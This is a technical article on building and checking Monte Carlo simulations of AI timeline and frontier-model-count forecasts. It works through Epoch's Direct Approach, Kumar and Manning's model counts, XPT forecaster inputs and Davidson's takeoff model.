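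Epoch enters a history of eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. If R is 10²⁵, the last year contributes 1 expected arrival, the two years before it contribute 2 × (1/100)^0.3 = 0.50, and the first eight contribute 0.03. The total is 1.53, so the chance of having seen no transformative AI is e^(−1.53), or 22%. The simulation multiplies the original weight on 10²⁵ by 0.22, then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

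| Requirement (FLOP) | Share of original weight kept, before rescaling |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 22% |
| 10²⁷ | 68% |
| 10³⁰ | 95% |

Imitating human scientists closely is probably a harder way to transform the economy than some others, so the method gives something like an upper bound on the compute required. Epoch therefore also moves every requirement closer to 10²⁵, shrinking the distance, measured in factors of ten, to five-sevenths of its original size. A requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, a hundredfold reduction, and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The direction is reasonable, but Epoch gives no derivation for five-sevenths.

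Updating on past runs also makes the forecast lopsided. Convergence Analysis tried different ranges in Epoch's interactive tool, whose median date was then 2033. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Changes in the other direction moved it much less, to 2025 at the earliest, because the update had already removed most of the low requirements.

### Putting limits on growth

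An input that grows for decades may need a ceiling. At the growth rates Epoch assumes, a single training run would eventually cost more than the world produces in a year. The Direct Approach limits spending on one run to a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. Epoch uses a gross world product of $117 trillion for 2023, which makes the interval roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

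Spending doesn't stop abruptly at the limit. If the trend gives a value v and the limit is l, the model uses

l × (1 − e^(−v / l))

When the trend is at a tenth of the limit, this lowers spending by only 5%. When the trend reaches the limit, spending is 63% of the limit, and when the trend is three times the limit, spending is 95% of it. Spending therefore starts to slow well before the trend reaches the limit, and a forecaster who assumes the limit has no effect until then will get later dates than expected.

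Some limits hardly matter because growth takes so long to reach them. Epoch caps the gains from specialising chips for AI at 250-fold, based partly on how far Google's specialised chips outperformed general ones. At the median growth rate of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the gains take 24 years to reach that cap. The published formula also takes the larger of the trend and the cap when it should take the smaller, presumably a slip in the write-up. Running the model once with a very high growth rate would quickly reveal such a mistake.

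### How links between inputs change the spread

The running example has so far treated D and g as independent, but they may be correlated. If AI progress is harder than it looks, the target may be further away and algorithms may improve more slowly, so a high D would go with a low g. The correlation could also be positive. A forecaster might be unsure how generously to count algorithmic gains, and a generous count could increase both the distance to the target and the yearly progress towards it.

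The logarithm of the wait is ln(D) − ln(g), so its variance is

σ_D² + σ_g² − 2ρσ_Dσ_g

where ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. The ranges in the example give σ_D = 0.541 and σ_g = 0.316.

| Correlation between ln(D) and ln(g) | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance of waiting over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 5 years | 2.7 to 9.1 years | 7% |
| 0 | 5 years | 2.2 to 11.2 years | 13% |
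| −0.5 | 5 years | 1.9 to 13.1 years | 18% |

Long climbs tend to come with fast growth when the correlation is positive, so the two partly cancel, and with slow growth when it is negative. The median doesn't move, so someone who looks only at the median won't notice if the model leaves out the correlation.

Linked draws take one extra line of code. The computer picks two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve. It uses z₁ for D and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ for g. With ρ = 0.5, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, D is 5.15 and g is 0.70, so the wait is 7.3 years. Without the link, g would be 0.60 and the wait would be 8.6 years.

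The AI Futures Project imposes correlations of this kind in its December 2025 model. It links the inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding to those for how quickly it improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments. Partly as a result, simulations with early dates tend to have fast progress afterwards. In 17% of all simulations, research taste improves enough that, after AI automates research, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. Some of this pattern would appear without the imposed correlation, because several inputs affect progress both before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo isn't sure the overall pattern is right, because if the milestone comes late, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated, which could make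 progress afterwards extremely fast.

Links can also come from the formula itself. Tadepalli calculates one ratio for AI's efficiency and another for its capability, and research can keep accelerating only if both are above 1. Both ratios have growth in research staff as their denominator. With every other input at its best guess, the ratios would be 1.4 and 4.6 if staff growth were at the low end of its range (1.9x a year), and 0.8 and 2.6 if it were at the high end (3.2x a year). The simulation correctly uses one staff growth rate for both ratios in each draw. Drawing a separate rate for each would remove the link and misstate how often both ratios are above 1.

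The modeller may be able to choose inputs that are close to independent and calculate the linked ones from them. Kwa's model uses one exponent for how much research progress depends on labour and another for how much it depends on compute. METR gives ranges for their sum (0.8 to 1) and for labour's share of it (0.12 to 0.35), draws those independently, and calculates the exponents from them. A high labour exponent then usually comes with a low compute exponent, as it should, without the modeller having to guess a correlation.

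When several parameters come from the same fitted curve, it is safer to draw them together than separately. In the scaling law used by the Direct Approach, the part of the loss due to limited data is B / tokens^β. DeepMind researchers originally fitted B = 411 and β = 0.28. Epoch later refitted the law to data it reconstructed from a published chart and, as Convergence Analysis reports, got B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. At 10 billion tokens, this part of the loss is 0.65 with the original pair and 0.42 with the new one. Combining the new B with the old β gives 3.3, which neither fit supports. A forecaster who has the original data can refit the curve to many random resamples and draw each pair of B and β from the same refit.

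### When forecasters supply the inputs

Asking outsiders for ranges partly protects against a modeller's own bias. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, can be used to check how well this works. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' median answers into that model.

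| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending on that run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Resulting chance that enough compute is available by 2050 | 46% | about 20% |

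The two sets of inputs lead to very different forecasts, mainly because they assume different growth in spending. By 2023 there was some evidence against the superforecasters' numbers. Epoch's estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside the 90% interval for their 2024 forecast, less than a year after the tournament closed. This was partly because the question asked about a chip's retail price at launch, while large companies pay a third to a half of that. But some participants had also started from outdated prices and, without realising it, forecast that future chips would be more expensive than existing ones.

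The result for transformative AI is more puzzling. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. A similar gap appears with the Direct Approach. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar found that the superforecasters' inputs gave 53% by 2070. Experts' inputs gave 65%, while their direct answer was 16%.

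Some of the gap comes from definitions. The direct question required world output to exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year, but Cotra's model only estimates when enough compute to train transformative AI will be available. When the question was about AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters gave 13%, still far below 35%. The tournament also had no question about how much compute transformative AI needs, so the calculation used Cotra's own distribution, which Hadshar doubts the forecasters would have accepted. The 35% therefore combines the forecasters' growth rates with Cotra's compute requirement, so it doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

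The direct answer isn't obviously better either. The same superforecasters gave growth above 15% a lower probability by 2100 (3%) than by 2070 (3.75%). Their record on AI has also been poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks by mid-2025, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Across the 38 questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the extrapolation either.

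For growth rates over the next few years, a measured trend with a generous range is probably better than a poll. A poll, preferably with many respondents, makes more sense for inputs with no trend to extrapolate. Asking the same people for the final date is also useful. If their date is far from the one their inputs produce, they may not accept the formula, and the forecaster should find out why the dates differ before publishing.

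### Common faults in the inputs

A common fault is leaving an uncertain input without a range, as the *AI 2027* model did with its shrink fraction. In every draw of METR's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and labour doubles each year until 2029, and both then slow on a fixed schedule. Software efficiency also starts at exactly fivefold growth a year, even though Kwa names measuring algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties. For a similar quantity, Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Fixing an input is legitimate if the result is explicitly conditional on it. Kwa does describe the forecast as one for current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, but readers who quote only the date leave out that condition.

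Another mistake is to count the same evidence in two inputs. In the Direct Approach, the staff poll on the slowdown factor took place when everyone knew that GPT-4 had not transformed the economy. If that knowledge influenced the answers, the later update for runs near 10²⁵ FLOP counted it again. Asking respondents to ignore recent models would help, though people aren't very good at that.

A milder version occurs when inputs share a dataset. Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated sources, but two of them rest on METR's suite of test tasks: the growth of the time horizon and how quickly work becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. If METR had underestimated how long its longest tasks take people, true horizon growth would be faster than measured, but there would also be more work in very long tasks. These errors would push the capability ratio in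 opposite directions, and independent draws cannot reproduce that.

Intervals that are too narrow are probably the most common fault, and they can come from sources that look precise. DeepMind's researchers reported such small errors for the scaling law that, by Epoch's estimate, they would have needed about 600,000 data points to justify them, but they probably had around 400. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, so the reported intervals were nearly 40 times too narrow. The Direct Approach had given the scaling-law parameter B a standard deviation of 25, while the refit put its standard error at 1,293.

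An interval can also become too narrow when a forecaster combines several sources. Tadepalli has four estimates of yearly efficiency growth, as factors of about 3.2, 2.7, 2.5 and 1.1. The simulation uses a single lognormal centred on their weighted average, 2.5, with a spread equal to the weighted average of the spreads within each source. That spread leaves out the disagreement between the sources. The lowest estimate carries a sixth of the weight, but it is almost six standard deviations below the centre, so practically no draw comes near it. A mixture would preserve the disagreement. For each draw, the computer would pick a source at random, according to the weights, and then draw a value from that source's distribution. About one draw in six would then have very slow efficiency growth.

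## Drawing the samples and checking the simulation

Once every input has a range, the simulation takes only a few lines of code. For the running example, with 2046 as the last year simulated, the steps are:

1. Pick two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve.
2. Calculate D = 3 × e^(0.541 × z₁).
3. Calculate g = 0.6 × e^(0.316 × z₂). For linked inputs, use ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ in place of z₂.
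4. Divide D by g to get the wait, and add it to 2027.
5. If the result is later than the end of 2046, record "not reached" instead of a date.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are 10,000 draws.
7. Sort the draws from earliest to latest, with every "not reached" at the end.
8. Read off the percentiles. The 1,000th draw is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile.

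For example, with z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = −1 and no link, D is 3.93, g is 0.44 and the wait is 9 years, so that draw's date is the start of 2036. About 1.3% of draws have no date by the end of 2046. They stay in the list, because deleting them would make every percentile earlier.

### How many draws are enough

Two runs of the same simulation with different random numbers give slightly different medians. Out of 1,000 draws, an average of 500 fall below the true median, with a standard deviation of √1000 / 2, or 15.8 draws. In the running example, about 127 of every 1,000 draws fall in the one-year window centered on the median, so a surplus of 15.8 draws on one side moves the median by about 15.8 / 127 = 0.12 years.

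This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws. The table gives one standard deviation of sampling error for the running example.

| Draws | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of waiting over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 years | 1.2 years | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.12 years | 0.38 years | 1.1 points |
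| 10,000 | 0.04 years (two weeks) | 0.12 years | 0.3 points |

The 90th percentile is about three times as noisy as the median because fewer draws fall near it. A forecaster needs more draws to quote the 95th or 99th percentile than to quote the median.

Most models have no formula for the sampling error, but the sorted draws give an estimate. With 1,000 draws, the true median lies between the 469th and 532nd values about 95% of the time. Running the whole simulation several times with different random numbers also gives an estimate.

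For the running example, 10,000 draws are plenty. The 80% interval is nine years wide, and more draws won't narrow it. Setting the median of g at 0.6 when it should be 0.5 would make the median wait 5 years instead of 6, an error 25 times as large as the sampling error.

### Latin hypercube sampling

Ten random draws have a 35% chance of missing the top tenth of D's distribution. Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. For ten draws, the program cuts each input's distribution into ten slices of equal probability and takes one value from each. It then shuffles each input's values separately and pairs them across inputs. For linked inputs, the forecaster can apply the method to z₁ and z₂ and combine them as in step 3.

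In the running example, 1,000 draws of this kind have a sampling error of roughly 0.07 years in the median, about the same as 3,300 ordinary draws. A laptop can make 3,300 ordinary draws in a fraction of a second, so the method isn't needed here. It is worth using when each draw takes minutes, and it helps most when the inputs affect the result more or less separately, because it spreads out the values of each input but not their combinations.

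### Checking the code

A program with a bug can produce a perfectly plausible-looking distribution, so the forecaster has to go looking for errors.

The best first test is a case with an exact answer, such as the running example, which should give a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 2.2 to 11.2 years. If 10,000 draws give a median of 5.3 years, there is a bug, because the difference is more than seven times the sampling error.

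Models in which the growth rate changes over time also need a test of their time step. If growth rises tenfold over the climb in the running example, the exact wait is 1.28 years. A program that updates the growth rate once a year gives 2.15 years, which is more than ten months too long, because it holds the rate fixed between updates while the true rate rises. Monthly updates give 1.37 years and daily updates give 1.28. Where no exact answer exists, the forecaster can halve the time step and see whether the date moves.

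Running the simulation with extreme inputs is another easy test, provided the forecaster writes down the expected result first. Zero growth should give no date, and a target equal to today's largest run should give today's date. A Reddit user ran a test of this kind on the *AI 2027* model by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds.

Plotting about twenty individual trajectories also helps, because a chart of percentiles can hide paths that jump or go backwards. Quantities that the model implies but doesn't report are worth checking too. When Epoch AI projected model counts, it added up the electricity that all the training runs would need and found the 2030 totals unreasonably high. It therefore lowered its assumed cost for the largest computing cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in its median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in its aggressive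 one. Training in the aggressive scenario would still need around 700 gigawatts, while most projections put total AI power demand worldwide at around 100 gigawatts.

A harder test is to give the model only what people knew at a past date, such as 2022, and compare its forecast with what happened next. The most recent data may be incomplete, which can make a good forecast look too high.

Finally, the forecaster should publish the code and the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that others can reproduce the same draws. The seed also helps the forecaster compare two versions of a model. If both use the same random numbers, most of the difference between their results comes from the change in the model and not from luck.

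### From inputs to a count of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. The output is a count instead of a date, but the sampling works the same way.

Each simulated run begins with the world's total compute for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a compute forecast written for *AI 2027*, and 6.3-fold, the trend in training compute from 2017 to 2023. The lower figure gets three-quarters of the weight, and the program adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. This error is so small that a run will almost never draw the historical rate of 6.3. The share of total compute that goes to training released models is fixed at 40% up to 2026 and 30% after that.

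The program then draws the largest model's share of the year's training compute, from 5% to 50% with a median of about 16%. It also draws how the compute is split between large and small models. At the central value of this split, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get 9%, and so on. The program picks random model sizes in each of these size classes until it has used up the class's compute, then counts the models above each threshold.

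Across 1,000 runs, the median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile) of 103 to 306. The median for models above 10²⁶ FLOP was 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

A hand calculation with every input at its median comes very close to these medians. If the largest model's share is s and sizes within the top class are evenly spread on a log scale, the average model in that class is 39% as large as the largest. The class therefore contains 0.9 / (0.39 × s) = 2.3 / s models, which is about 15 when s is 16%. The next class has a tenth of the compute and models a tenth as large, so it also contains about 15. Each year therefore adds about 15 models for every factor of ten between 10²⁵ FLOP and that year's largest run.

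The calculation starts from the 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the notable models of 2023, four of which were above 10²⁵ FLOP. For 2024, it uses the actual largest model in the data, GPT-4o, as Kumar and Manning did.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁵ | Total by hand | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 23 | 46 | 45 |
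| 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 32 | 78 | 77 |
| 2027 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 39 | 116 | 117 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 48 | 164 | 165 |

The close match is good evidence that the code does what the paper describes. The total accelerates without growing exponentially because the largest run grows by roughly half an order of magnitude or a little more each year, so each year adds seven to nine more models than the year before.

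The paper also considers thresholds that move with the frontier, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Under that rule, the median number of new models stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The number of new models is 2.3 / s, which doesn't depend on total compute. It stays stable because s has the same range every year, so the result isn't independent evidence that a moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models steady.

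With 1,000 runs, the sampling error is about 2 models in the median and 8 in the 95th percentile. In the paper's reruns, changing the assumptions had a much larger effect.

| Change to the main forecast | Median above 10²⁵ by end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Flat distribution for the largest model's share | 137 | 88 to 287 |
| Historical growth gets half the weight | 195 | 115 to 363 |
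| 70% to 90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 132 to 380 |
| Smaller models get much more of the compute | 359 | 205 to 637 |

The median from the last rerun is above the 95th percentile of the main forecast. That rerun is one way to correct for the error caused by small models missing from the data. The main interval was not designed to cover that error.

The paper also reports a rerun with a milder shift towards smaller models, but its numbers are all identical to those from the rerun in which more compute goes to training. One set is probably a copying error, most likely the one for the milder shift. Both sets have a 2024 median of 46 models, double the main forecast's 23. Raising training's share of compute from 40% to 90% could explain that increase, but a milder shift towards smaller models should not double the count when the stronger shift lowers it to 19. A reader with the code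 and seed could check this in minutes.

Kumar and Manning checked the model against the counts for 2020 to 2023 and found that all of them fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold. That seems too strong, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include all the test years.

### Scenarios with an interval inside each

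Epoch AI published its projection of model counts a month later and took the opposite approach. It first projected the number of notable models released each year, then drew a size for each from the historical spread of sizes below the largest run. Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
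| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers uncertainty about the other three inputs: how much computation a dollar buys, how long the largest run lasts, and how model sizes are distributed. The interval leaves out uncertainty about investment and both model counts, so the result has an 80% chance of falling within it if investment and the counts follow the scenario exactly. Someone who reads the median scenario's interval as an 80% forecast of the actual count will be far too confident.

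The outer scenarios don't fix this, because Epoch AI gives them no probabilities. It calls them plausible extremes and says the conservative combination of low investment and few companies at the frontier isn't necessarily likely. A forecaster who wanted one overall interval could use a mixture of the scenarios, weighted perhaps 20%, 60% and 20%. Drawing investment and the model counts from their own distributions, with links between them, would be better still.

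The past-date test was stricter than Kumar and Manning's. Using only data up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds, and was off by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. However, the test extrapolated training compute directly, so it didn't check the part of the forecasting model that derives compute from investment.

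For the start of 2027, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 30 or so in Epoch's median scenario. For the start of 2028, the figures are 47 and 80.

### How the counts have turned out

The early counts fit the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP reasonably well. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much compute. According to *Data on AI Models*, developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, which is Kumar and Manning's median. But this is an extrapolation, and Epoch also listed 22 other models that might have reached 10²⁵ FLOP. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been from 33 to 55, a range not much narrower than the forecast's 90% interval of 32 to 64 for the end of that year.

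There were fewer known models above 10²⁶ FLOP than forecast. The mid-2025 list had two with estimates that high, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 brings the total to three. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven, with a 90% interval of 3 to 11. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was two models above 10²⁷ FLOP. None is known, although the forecast interval includes zero.

It is hard to tell whether the forecasts were too high or the data are missing. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including almost all the leading models of the past year. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Any count for the end of 2026 is therefore a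 minimum.

Even when a model has a compute estimate, the estimate can put it on the wrong side of a threshold. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives 90% error ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on the quality of the evidence. If the best estimate for a model is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the error range is a factor of 10, there is roughly a one in five chance that the true figure is below 10²⁵. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which was actually trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴.

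Some of the inputs are easier to check than the counts. For the 3.4-fold growth rate in their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a rising share of it in use for AI. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth may be slowing, since Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2.25-fold assumption still looks low, but it has a modest effect on the forecast. In the calculation by hand, raising total growth from 4.1-fold to fivefold a year increases the 2028 total from 164 to 186.

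The database's coverage of smaller models will matter more by the end of 2028, when 10²⁵ FLOP will be about a thousandth of the largest run's compute, as 10²³ FLOP was in 2025. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notability. A regulator who has to count every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, notable or not, should probably expect more than 165.

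## Reading and reporting the spread of dates

A simulation produces thousands of dates, but most readers will remember only one. In the running example, that date could be 3.4, 5 or 6.1 years away, depending on which summary the forecaster quotes.

| Summary | Wait | Date | Share of draws that arrive by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.2 years | March 2029 | 10% |
| Mode (most likely date) | 3.4 years | May 2030 | 27% |
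| Median | 5 years | start of 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.1 years | early 2033 | 62% |
| 90th percentile | 11.2 years | early 2038 | 90% |

The summaries differ because the waits are skewed. No wait can be shorter than zero, but a few last more than twenty years. The mode is the date around which the draws are most densely packed. A few very long waits pull the mean above the median. For a lognormal wait with median m,

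mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ² / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. In the example, σ² = 0.541² + 0.316² = 0.393.

### Which summary to quote

The most likely date is usually a poor headline figure. In this forecast, nearly three-quarters of the draws fall after it. Even the most likely calendar year, 2030, has only a 15% chance.

The mode can also move earlier just because the forecaster has become less certain. Suppose the forecaster widens the 80% interval for D from 1.5–6 to 0.75–12, keeping the median at 3. The median wait is still 5 years, but the mode falls to 1.4 years and the mean rises to 9.4. Someone who follows only the "most likely date" would mistakenly think the forecaster now expects the training run two years sooner.

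The mode is hard to read off a simulation. In a chart of 10,000 draws with one bar per month, the tallest bars should each contain about 130 draws, with a random error of about 11. That error is enough to put the tallest bar almost anywhere between 2.5 and 4.5 years.

The mean is useful when costs build up over time. A funder who pays $1 million a year until the training run happens should budget for the mean cost of $6.1 million, not the median of $5 million. For most other purposes the median is better, because it doesn't depend on exactly how long the longest waits are.

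Many decisions depend on the chance of arrival by a particular date. In the example, that chance is about 21% within 3 years and 87% within 10. A company that needs three years to prepare its protections would be too late in about a fifth of the draws.

The 80% interval of 2.2 to 11.2 years leaves out 10% of the draws at each end. Some statistical software instead reports the shortest interval that contains 80% of the draws. Here that interval would be 1.3 to 8.8 years, with an 18% chance of a later date and less than a 2% chance of an earlier one. Both are correct 80% intervals, so a report has to specify which one it uses.

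### Draws without a date

Some draws may never reach the target, because growth stops or the capability needs something that larger training runs can't supply. Suppose the forecaster gives this outcome a 15% chance and leaves the running example unchanged for the other 85%.

| | Every draw arrives | 15% never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 3 years | 21% | 18% |
| 10th percentile | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
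| Median | 5 years | 5.75 years |
| 80th percentile | 8.5 years | 13.3 years |
| 90th percentile | 11.2 years | none |
| Mean | 6.1 years | none |

Only 85% of the draws have an arrival date, so the median of all draws is the 59th percentile (0.5 / 0.85) of the dated draws, or 5.75 years. The 90th percentile doesn't exist because it falls among the 15% without a date. The mean doesn't exist either, because those draws have no finite value to average.

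A program that skips missing values will still print a mean of 6.1 years and a median of 5, as before. These figures describe how long the wait will be if the run happens at all. They can be useful, but a reader who takes them for the whole forecast will miss the 15% chance that it doesn't happen.

A draw can also lack a date because the simulation stopped too soon. The forecaster can tell the difference by moving the cut-off year later. In the original example, 1.3% of draws have no date by the end of 2046, and extending the simulation by ten years reduces this to 0.2%. With the 15% included, the share falls only from 16.1% to 15.2%, and further extensions would leave it at 15%.

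### When the median-input run misleads

In the running example, setting both inputs to their medians gives 5 years, which is also the median of the draws. The two match because the formula divides one lognormal by another. Many published models don't have this property.

Suppose a capability requires two things, such as a large enough training run and a new source of training data, and the wait for each has the same distribution as in the running example. In the median-input run, both arrive after 5 years, so the result is 5 years. But if the two waits are independent, the chance that both things have arrived by then is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. That chance reaches 50% after about 7.0 years, when each has a √0.5, or 71%, chance of having arrived. With three requirements, the median would be 8.4 years, although the median-input run would still give 5.

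If either development is enough by itself, the error goes the other way, and the median wait is 3.6 years. In both cases, the error shrinks if the two waits tend to be long or short together, and disappears if they are always equal.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project lists the median-input run, in which every input is set to its median, separately from the forecast's median and warns that the two can differ significantly. An either-or assumption has no median to use as an input, so the project gave two median-input dates for a superhuman coder from its old time-horizon model. The dates were January 2027 if growth in the time horizon accelerates and September 2028 if it is exponential, and neither is the median of the whole forecast.

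A median-input run is still useful for explaining a model, because it is one consistent history that a reader can follow from year to year. Plotting the median of every quantity in every year doesn't give such a history, because the simulation with the median value for chips in 2035 is probably not the one with the median value for algorithms.

### Reading Davidson's table

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ran 10,000 simulations of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. The simulations estimate the date of full automation, the first year in which AI could readily perform every cognitive task in the economy, whether or not it is actually used for them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

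The main and "aggressive" runs differ in the training compute assumed necessary for full automation. With 2020 algorithms, the median is about 10³⁶ FLOP in the main run and about 10³¹ FLOP in the aggressive run.

| Percentile | Main run | Aggressive run |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
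| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| 99th | 2100 or later | 2100 or later |

In the main run, 10% of the simulations reach full automation by about August 2029 and half do by the spring of 2043. The table gives dates to more decimal places than its precision justifies. Judging from the spacing of the percentiles, the sampling error in the median is roughly a quarter of a year, even with 10,000 draws.

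The upper half of the distribution is much more spread out than the lower half. The 20th percentile is less than 11 years before the median, but the 80th is 27 years after it. The table lists the 90th percentile only as "2100 or later" because the simulation ends in 2100, so an 80% interval would run from 2029.6 to an unknown date after 2100. The full results give an 89% chance of full automation before 2100, so 11% of the simulations have no date.

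The full results also list a mean of 2051.5, even though 11% of the dates are missing. The program presumably entered 2100 for every simulation that had not finished. Joining the percentiles with straight lines gives a mean of about 2053 if one counts each missing date as 2100, and about 2047 if one leaves the missing dates out. The listed mean is much closer to 2053.

The mean depends on the date at which the simulation stops, because some simulations have not reached full automation by then. If those simulations would have reached it in 2200 on average, the mean would be about 2062. If some would never have reached it, there would be no mean. The median is 2043.3 in every case.

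The aggressive run lowers the median compute requirement by a factor of 100,000, which brings the median date forward by nearly ten years, to 2033.7. The 10th percentile moves by less than three years, while the 90th moves from 2100 or later to 2054.9. The aggressive run is a complete forecast for someone who accepts the lower requirement. Its median date is not a rare best case even in the main run, where roughly 23% of simulations give a date of 2033.7 or earlier.

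Davidson also reports the length of "takeoff", the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median length in the main run is 2.9 years, but the median date for 20% automation, 2038.3, is five years before the median date for full automation. These figures are consistent because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.

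The takeoff figures also include only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. In most of the other 11%, AI is hard to develop, and takeoff in this model tends to be slow in such cases. If all of that 11% have longer takeoffs than the typical simulation, the median across all simulations is about 3.5 years.

The median-input run also gives a noticeably different answer for takeoff. With every input at Davidson's best guess, takeoff lasts about 5 years. For most inputs, the best guess is the median of the distribution Davidson specified. But the program redraws any combination of inputs which implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowers the median distance to climb during takeoff from 4 factors of ten to 3.3 and shortens the median takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate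 than the rest of the economy shortens it further, to about 3 years.

The difference is much smaller for the dates. Best-guess inputs give full automation in 2044, and the median of the draws is 2043.3. Checking that the two agree for one output therefore doesn't show that they agree for another.

This forecast uses inputs from 2023. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and the AI Futures Project says newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

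### A survey with two very different averages

Expert surveys produce skewed dates too. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Among the 170 respondents, the median answer for the 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

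Respondents could not choose a year before 2012, but they could choose one as late as 5000. Among the 163 people who gave a year for the 50% chance, a single answer of 5000 would have raised the mean by about 18 years and barely moved the median. Such an answer raises the mean even more in a small group. For the 90% chance, the 26 respondents from a Greek association of AI researchers had a median of 2093 and a mean of 2292.

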